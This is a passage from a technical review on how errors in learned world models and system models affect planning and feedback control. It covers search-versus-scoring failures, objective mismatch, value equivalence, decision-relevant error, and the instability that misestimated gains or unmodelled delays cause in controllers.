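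For each of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, they then counted the problems that a plan from some round had solved but the final plan failed. Some combinations used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples action sequences but averages them with weights that depend on their scores. The table shows eight of the 13 combinations. LeWM is LeWorldModel, the small model that Maes and colleagues built, and JEPA-WM is another published model that predicts embeddings.

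| World model and task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 (8%) |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 |
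| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 |

The final plan lost between 14% and 68% of the problems in seven of the 13 combinations, and at most 8% in the other six.

These percentages overstate the harm from searching longer, because they compare the final plan with the best of up to 30. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 82% of the problems in some round but never more than 56% in any one round. Even if success only fluctuated from round to round, the final plan would fail on some problems that an earlier plan had solved. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan lost 16% by this count, although the overall success rate fell only from 68% at its best to 64%. The fall on Wall, from 56% to 39%, is much harder to explain by fluctuation.

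### The part played by faulty labels

Tian and colleagues traced much of the failure on Wall to an error in the published training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same fault.

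Further training on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The same amount of further training on the original positions had little effect. The result on Wall therefore comes mostly from one systematic error in the records, which more records of the same kind would have repeated. The researchers report no such error for Cube or Reacher, where the final plans also lost problems.

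Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data raised success on Wall to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside that range, and the limit slightly reduced success. Many of the failed plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues found that the model's own output barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. They compared several scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted final states looked like real arrivals at the goal.

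### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues proposed a check that compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts for them. It works as follows:

1. Train a small network on pairs of successive real states to estimate the action taken between them.
2. During planning, apply this network to each pair of successive predicted states.
3. Compare the estimated action with the planned one, and add a penalty to the plan's cost that grows with the mismatch.

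Each step of these world models covers five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same next state. The check therefore compares only the sum of the five. In the two-room navigation task TwoRoom, the small network recovered this sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of the individual actions were no better than always guessing their average.

With the check, the final plan's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. On Wall, penalizing plans on which an ensemble of five predictors disagreed gave a success rate of only 0.61. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained on the same data can share an error.

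The check brought no significant gain on the six combinations that had lost few problems, and the success rate of JEPA-WM on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block, fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The check tests only whether a predicted movement is consistent with its action, so a wrong prediction can still pass.

Replanning made the problem much less visible. In the standard test on Wall, each search stops after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and the agent can plan again from where it ends up. With two plans, the unmodified planner solved 88% of the problems and the planner with the check solved 89%. On Cube, where the searches ran longer, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

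### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. More search might solve this problem, but it could make matters worse if the model overrates bad plans. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of failure on short tasks with a known solution. After a failure, they compared the predicted cost of the known solution with the predicted costs of the candidates the planner had tried. If the known solution had the lowest cost, the planner would have chosen it had it been among the candidates, so they counted a search failure. Otherwise, they counted a scoring failure.

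On PushT, most failures came from the search. In the standard evaluation episodes, the known solution had the lowest predicted cost in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. The results were the opposite on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where in all 67 failures with DINO-WM the planner had tried at least one candidate whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's.

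The scoring method was sound, but it relied on inaccurate predictions. When Jia and colleagues calculated the cost on Metaworld from images of the plans' real outcomes, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When they used the predicted outcomes, the AUROC was 0.54. The known solution, whose true cost was 0, had a typical predicted cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans the planner chose. When the planner chose among 30 action sequences taken from demonstrations, its choice succeeded on 50% of tasks, compared with 45% for a random choice. Choosing by the cost of the real outcomes would have succeeded on 80%.

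Jia and colleagues explain this with the optimizer's curse. They write the predicted cost as the real cost plus an error of typical size σ. Under idealized assumptions, the real cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best of N candidates by at most

2σ√(2 log N)

on average. When σ is small, the choice is nearly the best available, and any failure means that the candidates were poor. When σ is large compared with the real differences between plans, the lowest predicted cost belongs mostly to the most overrated plan. An error common to all the candidates doesn't affect the choice, so σ measures only the part that varies between them. The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates and errors unrelated to the real costs. The cross-entropy method breaks the first assumption by adapting its samples, so the researchers used the formula only to make predictions that they could test.

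One such test used a search four times larger. On PushT, successes with DINO-WM rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

Another test used the same PushT tasks and changed only the model's accuracy, by storing its predictor with fewer bits per number. With DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. The kind of failure therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

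On Wall, Jia and colleagues counted 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM as search failures, while Tian and colleagues found that searching longer reduced success. Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. The model may overrate the final plan relative to an earlier plan that worked, yet still predict a higher cost for it than for a route through the door that the planner never tried. A longer search would then help only if it found that route.

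### Searches that did no harm

The harm does not appear in every case. With DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze, Tian and colleagues found that the final plan solved every problem that a plan from any round had solved. Jia and colleagues found that a larger search improved results on PushT. In these tasks, the models' errors were apparently small compared with the differences between good and bad plans.

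A planner that uses the model's derivatives might exploit errors more than one that draws samples, because the derivatives point directly towards actions with higher predicted rewards. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards. The planner started from a plan that MPPI had found by sampling. It then repeatedly made a linear approximation of the world model around the current plan and solved that easier problem to get an improved plan.

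Younger compared the return predicted for each executed plan with the discounted return the robot then received. All the planners overestimated the actual return by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 when planning 30. At 30 steps, the derivative-based planner's overestimate was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than those of the sampling planners, too little to distinguish from chance. Without the sampled starting plan, this planner had the largest overestimates at 20 and 30 steps.

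Younger's result is evidence against a special weakness in this derivative-based planner, but it does not show that the planners avoided exploiting the model. An overestimate of about 2 is large when average returns for a whole episode were mostly below 3. Some of it was expected, because Younger trained the estimate of rewards beyond the planning horizon to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. Finding out how much came from selection would also require measuring the overestimate for plans drawn at random. The experiment covered only two tasks with two-dimensional actions, and Younger trained a single model for each setting.

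## Which prediction errors change the decision

A planner will choose the best plan as long as its model ranks that plan first. Overrating every plan by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but even small errors can put the wrong plan first if they differ between plans. The average prediction error that training usually minimizes is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model will be for planning.

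### A tiny error that matters and a huge one that doesn't

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which earns c if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε/2 |
| Predicted chance of success | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε/2 |

The model predicts that switching from the first action to the second gains cε/2, but switching actually loses cε/2. This holds for every ε above zero. As with the reversed policies at the pump, the loss is small when the error is small. With ε = 0.02 and a reward of c = 100, the wrong choice loses 1.

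In the second example, the next state has two parts, and only one of them affects the reward. The model predicts that part perfectly and always gets the other wrong. A pump simulator would do this if it predicted everything that affects the reward correctly but showed a warning lamp as on when it is always off. The L1 error is therefore 2, the maximum, but every policy has the same value in the model as in reality, so planning with the model loses no value.

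The same model can also be reliable for one decision and unreliable for another. Suppose one action succeeds a quarter of the time, a second succeeds about a quarter of the time, and a third succeeds three quarters of the time. A model with a small error in the second action's chances can safely choose between the first and the third, but may choose wrongly between the first and the second. Zhu and colleagues therefore test each proposed change of policy separately. If π₀ is the current policy and π₁ the proposed one, then

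true gain ≥ predicted gain − error in the value of π₁ − error in the value of π₀

so the change is an improvement whenever the predicted gain exceeds the two errors added together. In practice, the planner needs an upper limit on those errors, which it has to get from real data. Zhu and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on learned models of small simulated systems, with 16 states and four actions. Over 11,520 requests, it cut harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. The data needed to approve a change grew as one over the square of the true gain, so the closest decisions needed the most data and had the least at stake.

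### Objective mismatch

Objective mismatch is the gap between what fitting optimizes, usually likelihood or average error, and the reward the user wants from the model. This gap can be large in the pump example. Suppose the operator has a thermometer, half of all days are hot, and the model class contains only models A and B.

| | Cool-day risk | Hot-day risk | Mean squared error | Plan | Actual earnings |
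|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pump | 0.02 | 0.18 | | fast when cool | 2.3 |
| Model A | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.0008 | slow every day | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0242 | fast when cool | 2.3 |

Model B's squared error is 30 times as large as model A's, but B only overestimates a risk that was already too high to take, so the decision stays the same. A's smaller error moves the estimated cool-day risk across the break-even point of 0.05, which changes the decision. With enough data, maximum likelihood selects A, and the operator loses 0.3 a day.

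When no model in the class is exactly right, the one that fits the data best may not produce the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) proposed searching the class for the model whose policy gets the most reward instead. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem "objective mismatch" and found that models with a higher one-step likelihood did not always give better control.

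With enough data on every action, maximizing likelihood conflicts with planning well only if the model class is misspecified. Every model in the class then makes some errors, and maximizing likelihood selects one without regard to whether its errors change the planner's decision.

### Value equivalence

Mistakes in the transition probabilities don't affect a policy's value if they leave the average value of the next state unchanged, according to the earlier formula for the error in that value. Suppose the next state can be worth 10, 6 or 2, with true probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A model that always predicts the middle state has an L1 error of 1, but this error doesn't affect the policy's value because the average is 6 under both the model and the true probabilities.

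Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

(T v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If the functions include each policy's own value function, both models also give every policy in the set the same value. This follows because a policy's value function is the only function that its Bellman update leaves unchanged.

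The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models are equivalent to the real system. If they contain all policies and all functions, a model has to match every reward and transition probability. With smaller sets, a simple model that cannot reproduce the system's behaviour may still be exactly right for planning. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but predicts the value of every policy correctly.

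A model that is equivalent to the true one under one reward may not be equivalent under another. If a new reward makes the three next states worth 10, 6 and 6, the true average becomes 7, but the model that always predicts the middle state still gives 6.

A model that meets a weaker requirement than value equivalence can still lead to bad decisions. It may predict the best achievable value correctly but be wrong about which policy achieves it. Matching the value of a single policy is not enough either. Zhu and colleagues describe a system in which one action always succeeds and the other always fails, and a model that swaps them. A policy that picks each action half the time has the same value in the model and in reality, but any change that improves it in the model makes it worse in reality.

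### Moving the error while keeping its total fixed

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested how much the location of an error matters. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open the door in a wall and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best policy takes 11 to 13 steps. The state has 12 numbers, and six of them matter: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a light that switches at every step and the positions of two objects that move at random.

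The researchers made 48 models by adding random noise of adjustable size to the true rules' predictions for either group of variables. The planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model, scored each predicted end state with an exact table of optimal values, and replanned after every move. It made 300 attempts with each model.

Each model's total error is its squared error averaged over all 12 variables and ten steps of prediction. Its decision-relevant error averages over only the six variables that matter for the decision. The table shows six of the models. Noise on the relevant variables is in grid cells, and noise on the others is a fraction of each variable's range.

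| Noise on relevant variables | Noise on irrelevant variables | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.120 | 69% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

Two models with almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, differed by 60 percentage points in success rate. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success rate was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error.

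The planner's score used only the six relevant variables, so noise on the others could not have affected its choices, as Wang and colleagues note. The results for noise on the relevant variables are more informative. Success hardly changed until this noise exceeded about 0.1 of a cell, because the planner rounded each predicted position to the nearest cell, which removed small errors. Above that level, success fell steeply. The same amount of noise also reduced success more when the planner looked four moves ahead than when it looked one or two ahead.

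The relevant variables depend on the task. In a second task on the same grid, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal, and the other square became a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour with one with equally strong noise on the switching light. In the first task, both succeeded 97% of the time. In the second, the model with the noisy colour fell to 82%, even though its total error was slightly lower than the other model's. Of its 240 attempts, 35 ended in the hazard. The paper calls this a reversal of the models' ranking, although they had tied in the first task.

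### Where decision-relevant error also fails

The results for neural networks trained on data from the grid were much less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues trained seven networks, varying the amount of data and how training weighted the errors, and five of them show the problem.

| Training | Transitions | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
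| Equal weights | 20,000 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Equal weights | 12,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |
| Extra weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant variables only | 20,000 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

The network with the lowest decision-relevant error was the worst for planning. Across all seven networks, both error measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with planning success, so larger errors tended to accompany better planning. Seven networks are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that the near-perfect correlation for artificial noise does not carry over to trained networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% result to drift, in which a network that has not learned the irrelevant variables soon predicts states unlike any in its training data. The measure does not capture this drift because it is computed on a different mix of actions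 than the planner uses.

Another network, trained on 12,000 random moves, never learned what happens when the agent picks up the key, because random moves seldom reach it. After a pickup, the network predicted 0.19 for the carrying variable, which had to exceed 0.5 for the door to open. Every plan that went through the door therefore looked impossible, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on the carrying variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. Pickups were so rare in the test data that errors on them barely affected the average.

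Weighting prediction errors by their relevance to the decision requires knowing which variables matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, but their estimates gave about 40% of the weight to irrelevant variables and predicted success no better than total error did. Mistakenly including one irrelevant variable, colour, weakened the correlation between error and success for the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did no harm, but only because the artificial noise affected all of them alike.

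### Convincing videos and a test for trusting them

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models that generate video can be judged by how real the video looks. Their planner generated a video of each candidate action's outcome and favoured actions whose videos ended closest to the goal. The tasks were kicking a ball in a gusty wind, moving a simulated robot arm and pushing blocks on a table, both in simulation and with recordings of a real robot. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

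Most of the training clips showed one default action. The researchers set the share of clips showing other actions to 25%, 5% or 0.5% to vary how well the data covered the actions the planner needed.

Their certificate is a number calculated from the training data and a validation set. For each fixed action b, it compares the planner with a policy that always takes b:

certificate = predicted advantage over b − ε̂ · ‖α_b − α_π‖

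Here ε̂ is the typical error in the model's predicted scores, after removing any part common to all actions. The ratio α_b measures how much more often "always take b" uses each action than the data did, and α_π is the same ratio for the planner. The double bars are the root-mean-square difference between these ratios over the data. The planner passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

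For example, suppose there are only two actions and the planner would choose the rarer one over the default. If the rarer action makes up a share p of the data, the difference between the ratios is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). With ε̂ = 0.05 and no tolerance, the planner passes only if the predicted advantage exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Share of the data with the rarer action | Difference between the ratios | Predicted advantage needed |
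|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 |

In the simulated block-pushing task, 22% of individual decisions passed a version of this test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The researchers then selected the 22% of decisions whose videos best matched the real outcome on a standard pixel-by-pixel score. Those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, which was worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

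The certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.67 over all decisions but only −0.40 among decisions made with the same trained model. Much of its success therefore came from identifying which models had poor data. The pixel score's correlation within one model was about −0.03. The certificate also worked with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, where regret averaged 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the others.

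A pass for a whole model means that no single action, taken every time, is likely to beat the planner by more than the tolerance, but a policy that varies its action with the scene might still do better. The version for individual decisions compares the chosen action only with others that the data cover adequately. The test approves only 4% of decisions at the lowest level of coverage and 37% at the highest. For the real robot recordings, Kim and colleagues could not carry out the actions that the robot had not taken, so they used a separate model to score the outcomes of those actions.

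### Fitting a model for the decision

If likelihood picks the wrong errors to accept, one can fit the model to the reward instead. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues do this in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022):

1. Find the optimal values of the actions in the current model, and the policy that follows from them.
2. Use real data to judge how good the result is.
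3. Adjust the model's parameters in the direction that would improve it.

The third step requires knowing how the optimal values change with the parameters. These values satisfy a Bellman equation, so one can differentiate that equation directly instead of differentiating through every step of the planning calculation. This kind of fitting has an advantage over likelihood when the model is misspecified, for instance because the network is too small. For the pump, it would choose model B, which leads to earnings of 2.3 a day, over the more accurate model A.

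Fitting to logged earnings does not remove the effects of a biased log. In the earlier log where only a tenth of the fast days were hot, running fast earned more on average than running slow, so the fit would still lead to running fast every day.

*Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* prepares the model for many policies at once. It seeks the model M̂ whose worst error in value, over a whole set of policies, is as small as possible:

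min over M̂ of max over π of | V(π) − V̂(π) |

Searching all policies for the worst case is hard, so the paper instead uses a second network, the critic, which learns to tell real next states from predicted ones and so shows where the model is wrong. A data-collecting policy is then rewarded for the model's one-step error, which leads it to those places in the real system. The model is refit with the new data, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that, if values change smoothly with the state, the error in any policy's value is at most a constant times the largest total one-step error that a data-collecting policy can accumulate.

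The substitute only partly meets the original aim, because a critic that compares whole next states also detects errors that don't affect reward, such as the static on the television. The paper acknowledges that the critic makes training less specific to the policies that matter.

In tests on five simulated control systems, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in regions where the dynamics change abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. On the pendulum, error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, although average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. But the likelihood model had only the original data, which under-represented these regions, while the new method collected more data there. The researchers also trained policies entirely inside each simulator. Policies from the new method's simulator came close to the best possible real reward on all four tasks,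 while those from the likelihood model's simulator failed on three. Both methods used a million real steps, but each collected its own data, so the test cannot separate the benefit of the new objective from that of better coverage.

An easier approach keeps the ordinary loss and gives some records more weight. Kim and colleagues first weighted the clips as if the data had covered all actions evenly, then according to how often the planner would choose each action. When 5% of the block-pushing clips showed other actions, the first weighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 and the second cut it to 0.14. At 0.5%, neither helped, because there were almost no relevant clips to reweight. On the robot arm pushing a block, the first weighting made decisions worse at the two higher levels of coverage. In Wang and colleagues' networks, extra weight on the relevant variables also lowered success from 75%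 to 35%.

Even when decision-aware fitting works, it ties the model to the reward or policies used in training. Suppose a cheaper spare part cuts the cost of a pump breakdown from 20 to 3. The break-even risk rises to one in three, and running fast is now better even on hot days. Model A puts the risk below one in three at both temperatures, so its plan runs the pump fast every day and earns 2.70. Model B still exaggerates the hot-day risk at 0.40, so its plan runs the pump slow on hot days and earns 2.47. The operator would have to refit Model B for the new cost, whereas a model with the correct risks gives the best plan at either cost.

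## Feedback control of physical systems: from lost performance to instability

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system's state and responds to it, often many times a second. Thermostats and the software that keeps a drone level both work this way. As with replanning, the repeated measurements correct many of a model's errors, but the size and timing of each correction still come from the model. If corrections are too strong or too late, each one can leave a bigger deviation than it removed. The system is then unstable, and deviations grow until a motor reaches its limit, a safety switch trips or something breaks.

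A wrong plan for the pump lost a limited amount each day, but an unstable controller can be worse than no controller. A small change in one estimated number can turn a slight loss of performance into instability.

### One wrong number

Let x be a system's deviation from its target and u the controller's input:

next x = 1.1x + u + noise

Without control, the deviation grows by 10% a step. A simple controller tries to cancel it completely. If b is the estimated effect of one unit of input, the controller sets u to −(1.1/b)x. The true effect is 1. With that value, none of the old deviation remains after a step, and x varies only because of new noise. With any other estimate, each step multiplies the old deviation by

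m = 1.1(1 − 1/b)

If m lies between −1 and 1, the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − m²) times the variance of the noise.

| Estimated effect b | m | Variance of x relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.12 | 1.015 |
| 0.8 | −0.275 | 1.08 |
| 0.55 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | unstable |

An estimate that is 20% too low raises the variance by only 8%, but an estimate below about 0.524 makes the system unstable. At 0.5, the deviation grows as fast as it would without control and changes sign at every step. This instability would not appear in a simulator fitted with b = 0.5, because there the same controller cancels every deviation in one step.

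Overestimates do much less harm because they make the corrections too weak rather than too strong. An estimate of 2 raises the variance by 43%, and the system stays stable for any estimate between 0.524 and 11.

Sampling error alone can cause the instability. Suppose an engineer knows the coefficient 1.1 and estimates b from n records, in which random inputs have the same variance as the noise. The typical error of the estimate is 1/√n. With 10 records, the estimate has a 6.6% chance of falling below 0.524. With 100 records, the chance is about one in a million, and the remaining problem is a small loss of performance. For small errors, the extra variance is about 1.21(b − 1)², which is typically 1.2% with 100 records and 0.3% with 400.

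### A delay that the model leaves out

Now suppose that each input takes one step longer to act:

next x = 1.1x + previous u + noise

An engineer who doesn't know about the delay may have both numbers exactly right and still choose a gain (the size of the correction per unit of deviation) of 1.1, which was ideal without the delay. Each correction then responds to a deviation that has changed by the time the correction takes effect.

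With gain k, the noise-free deviation follows the rule next x = 1.1x − k · (previous x). The roots of z² − 1.1z + k = 0 determine whether it grows or shrinks, and it dies out only if k is between 0.1 and 1. At k = 1.1, the system oscillates with swings that grow by 4.9% a step, doubling about every 15 steps. At k = 0.5, the swings shrink by 29% a step. An engineer who knows about the delay can do better than any fixed gain by predicting the next x from the current x and the input already on its way, and choosing an input to cancel the predicted deviation one step later.

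| Controller | Variance of x without the delay | Variance of x with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1.1 | 1.00 | unstable |
| Gain 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.88 |
| Designed for the delay | unstable | 2.21 |

Each model's best controller is unstable on the other system. The gain of 0.5 is stable on both systems but performs somewhat worse on each than that system's best controller.

More data would not necessarily reveal the problem. Suppose the engineer collects data in many short runs, changing the input at random every ten steps, and fits b in the model without a delay. On nine steps out of ten, the previous input equals the current one, so the estimate converges to 0.9 as data grow. This looks like an ordinary 10% error, which would barely matter if there were no delay, but the resulting gain of 1.22 makes the real system unstable. If the engineer instead changes the input at random on every step,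 the estimate converges to 0, because the current input has not yet had any effect. An estimate of 0 at least makes it obvious that something is wrong with the model. Both values are the best fit to their data that a model without a delay allows.

Refitting the model while the controller runs can make the oscillation worse. Once the oscillation at a gain of 1.22 is much larger than the noise, a fit to the new data puts the actuator's strength between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on where in the swing the data end. The controller raises its gain to between 2 and 3 to compensate for the apparently weak actuator, and the swings then grow faster.

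Control engineers met a similar problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. The stability proofs assumed a model with the right number of state variables. In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues simulated several adaptive controllers on systems with fast dynamics that the model omitted. A fast oscillating command, or even a constant disturbance, could make the gains drift upwards until the system became unstable.

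### Certainty equivalence in linear quadratic control

Engineers rarely try to cancel every deviation at any price, because large inputs use energy and wear out equipment. The standard textbook problem, the linear quadratic regulator, charges for both. The state x and input u are now lists of numbers, and the system follows

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

The controller should minimize the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the weights on deviations and inputs. If A and B are known, the best controller is u = Kx, where the matrix K comes from solving the Riccati equation. A certainty-equivalent controller uses the K that would be best for the fitted matrices.

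Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the fitted A and B are both within ε of the true ones, and ε is small enough, this controller's extra cost is at most a constant times ε². Estimation error usually shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so the extra cost falls as 1/N. The square arises because a small error in the model moves K by a proportionate amount, and near the best K the cost rises with the square of the distance from it.

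The table below shows the effect in the scalar system without a delay. Its last column gives the extra loss when x² and u² are weighted equally, compared with the best controller for that weighting.

| Estimated effect b | Extra variance when cancelling x completely | Extra cost when also charging for input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 0.55 | 430% | 8% |
| 0.5 | unstable | 11% |

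Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. Penalizing input lowers the controller's gain, from 1.1 to 0.70 with an exact model, and the controller remains stable for estimates as low as about 0.11.

The theorem requires the real system to be linear, so the model class must be correct. Q must penalize every direction of the state, and R every direction of the input. The system must be controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. ε must also be small enough, with a threshold that depends on the system. The constants in the bound grow quickly as the optimally controlled system gets closer to instability or as the inputs have less influence on the state.

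These constants are large even for an easy system. For the scalar system with equal penalty weights, the paper's first theorem gives a guarantee only if both parameter errors are below about 0.0007, but the controller remains stable with errors in b that are hundreds of times larger. The theorem gives the rate at which losses fall, but it is too conservative for an engineer to use to judge whether a particular fitted model is good enough.

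Mania and colleagues compare this with an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which chooses a controller to work for every model within the error range. In the scalar example, the robust design's guarantee covers errors of up to about 0.07, a hundred times larger than the guarantee for certainty equivalence allows. But the bound on its extra cost falls only in proportion to ε, and so as 1/√N. Dean and colleagues had also found in experiments that the robust controller handled larger errors, while certainty equivalence did better once the errors were small.

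### The cost that remains when the model class is wrong

The 1/N rate stops applying if no model in the class matches the system. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a controller that learns during operation and starts with a set of template matrices from related systems. The controller assumes that the true A and B are a weighted sum of the templates, so it learns only the weights. In the paper's example, a cart balancing a pole, this meant learning 5 numbers instead of 20.

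The templates come from data on other systems, so the true matrices may not be an exact weighted sum of them. Let d measure this mismatch, with d = 0 for a correct set of templates. The algorithm fits the weights by least squares, computes the certainty-equivalent controller and runs it for a period, then refits and doubles the length of the next period. If the state or the gains exceed a preset limit, the algorithm returns permanently to a safe starting controller.

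The regret is the total cost so far minus what the best controller would have paid on average over the same time. After T steps, leaving out constants, the expected regret is at most

| Case | Part due to estimating the weights | Part due to misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| The controller must add random test inputs | √T · log T | √d · T |
| Ordinary noise reveals the weights | log² T | d² · T |

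The estimation part grows more and more slowly, so its average contribution per step falls towards zero, but the misspecification part adds the same amount at every step for as long as the controller runs. Lee, Rantzer and Matni say that the misspecification part is unavoidable unless the algorithm also updates the templates.

The loss depends on d differently in the two cases because only one uses test inputs. Without them, the model error due to the mismatch is proportional to d, so the loss is proportional to d², as in the result of Mania and colleagues. With them, the algorithm keeps the variance of the test inputs above a multiple of √d, and the disturbance they cause adds a similar amount to the loss at every step.

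As with the one-risk pump model, the wrong model can still be the better choice at first. Suppose the scalar controller that cancels x keeps its estimate of b fixed at 0.8. Its extra loss is 0.08 per step, in units of the noise variance. If learning b from scratch led to a total extra loss of 10√T over T steps, the fixed estimate would have the lower total for about the first 15,000 steps.

In the cart-pole simulations with template mismatches of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the regret started well below that of learning all 20 numbers but eventually exceeded it. The same happened with templates learned from recordings of five other cart-poles, where the mismatch was 0.20. These runs did not meet the theorems' strict conditions, but the regret followed the predicted trends.

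The theorems cover lost performance but not instability caused by a large mismatch. They assume an initial stabilizing controller and a d small enough for the fitted controllers to stabilize the real system. As a possible remedy, Lee, Rantzer and Matni suggest estimating A and B from scratch at the same time and switching to these estimates once they are more accurate than the templates, but they leave the analysis to later work.

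### Control from partial, noisy measurements

So far the controller could measure the whole state, but many real controllers can't. A sensor may measure an arm's position but not its speed, and every reading contains some noise. These controllers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter uses the model to predict the next measurement, then corrects its state estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. The controller treats this estimate as the true state. For a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, this combination is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, and it is optimal if the model is exact.

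LQG uses the model twice: the controller uses it to choose the input, and the filter uses it to predict the input's effect. If the input has a slightly stronger effect on the real system than in the model, the filter mispredicts the effect of each correction and attributes part of the difference to the state or to noise. The controller then responds to this wrong estimate with another input, whose effect the filter also mispredicts, so the two errors can reinforce each other.

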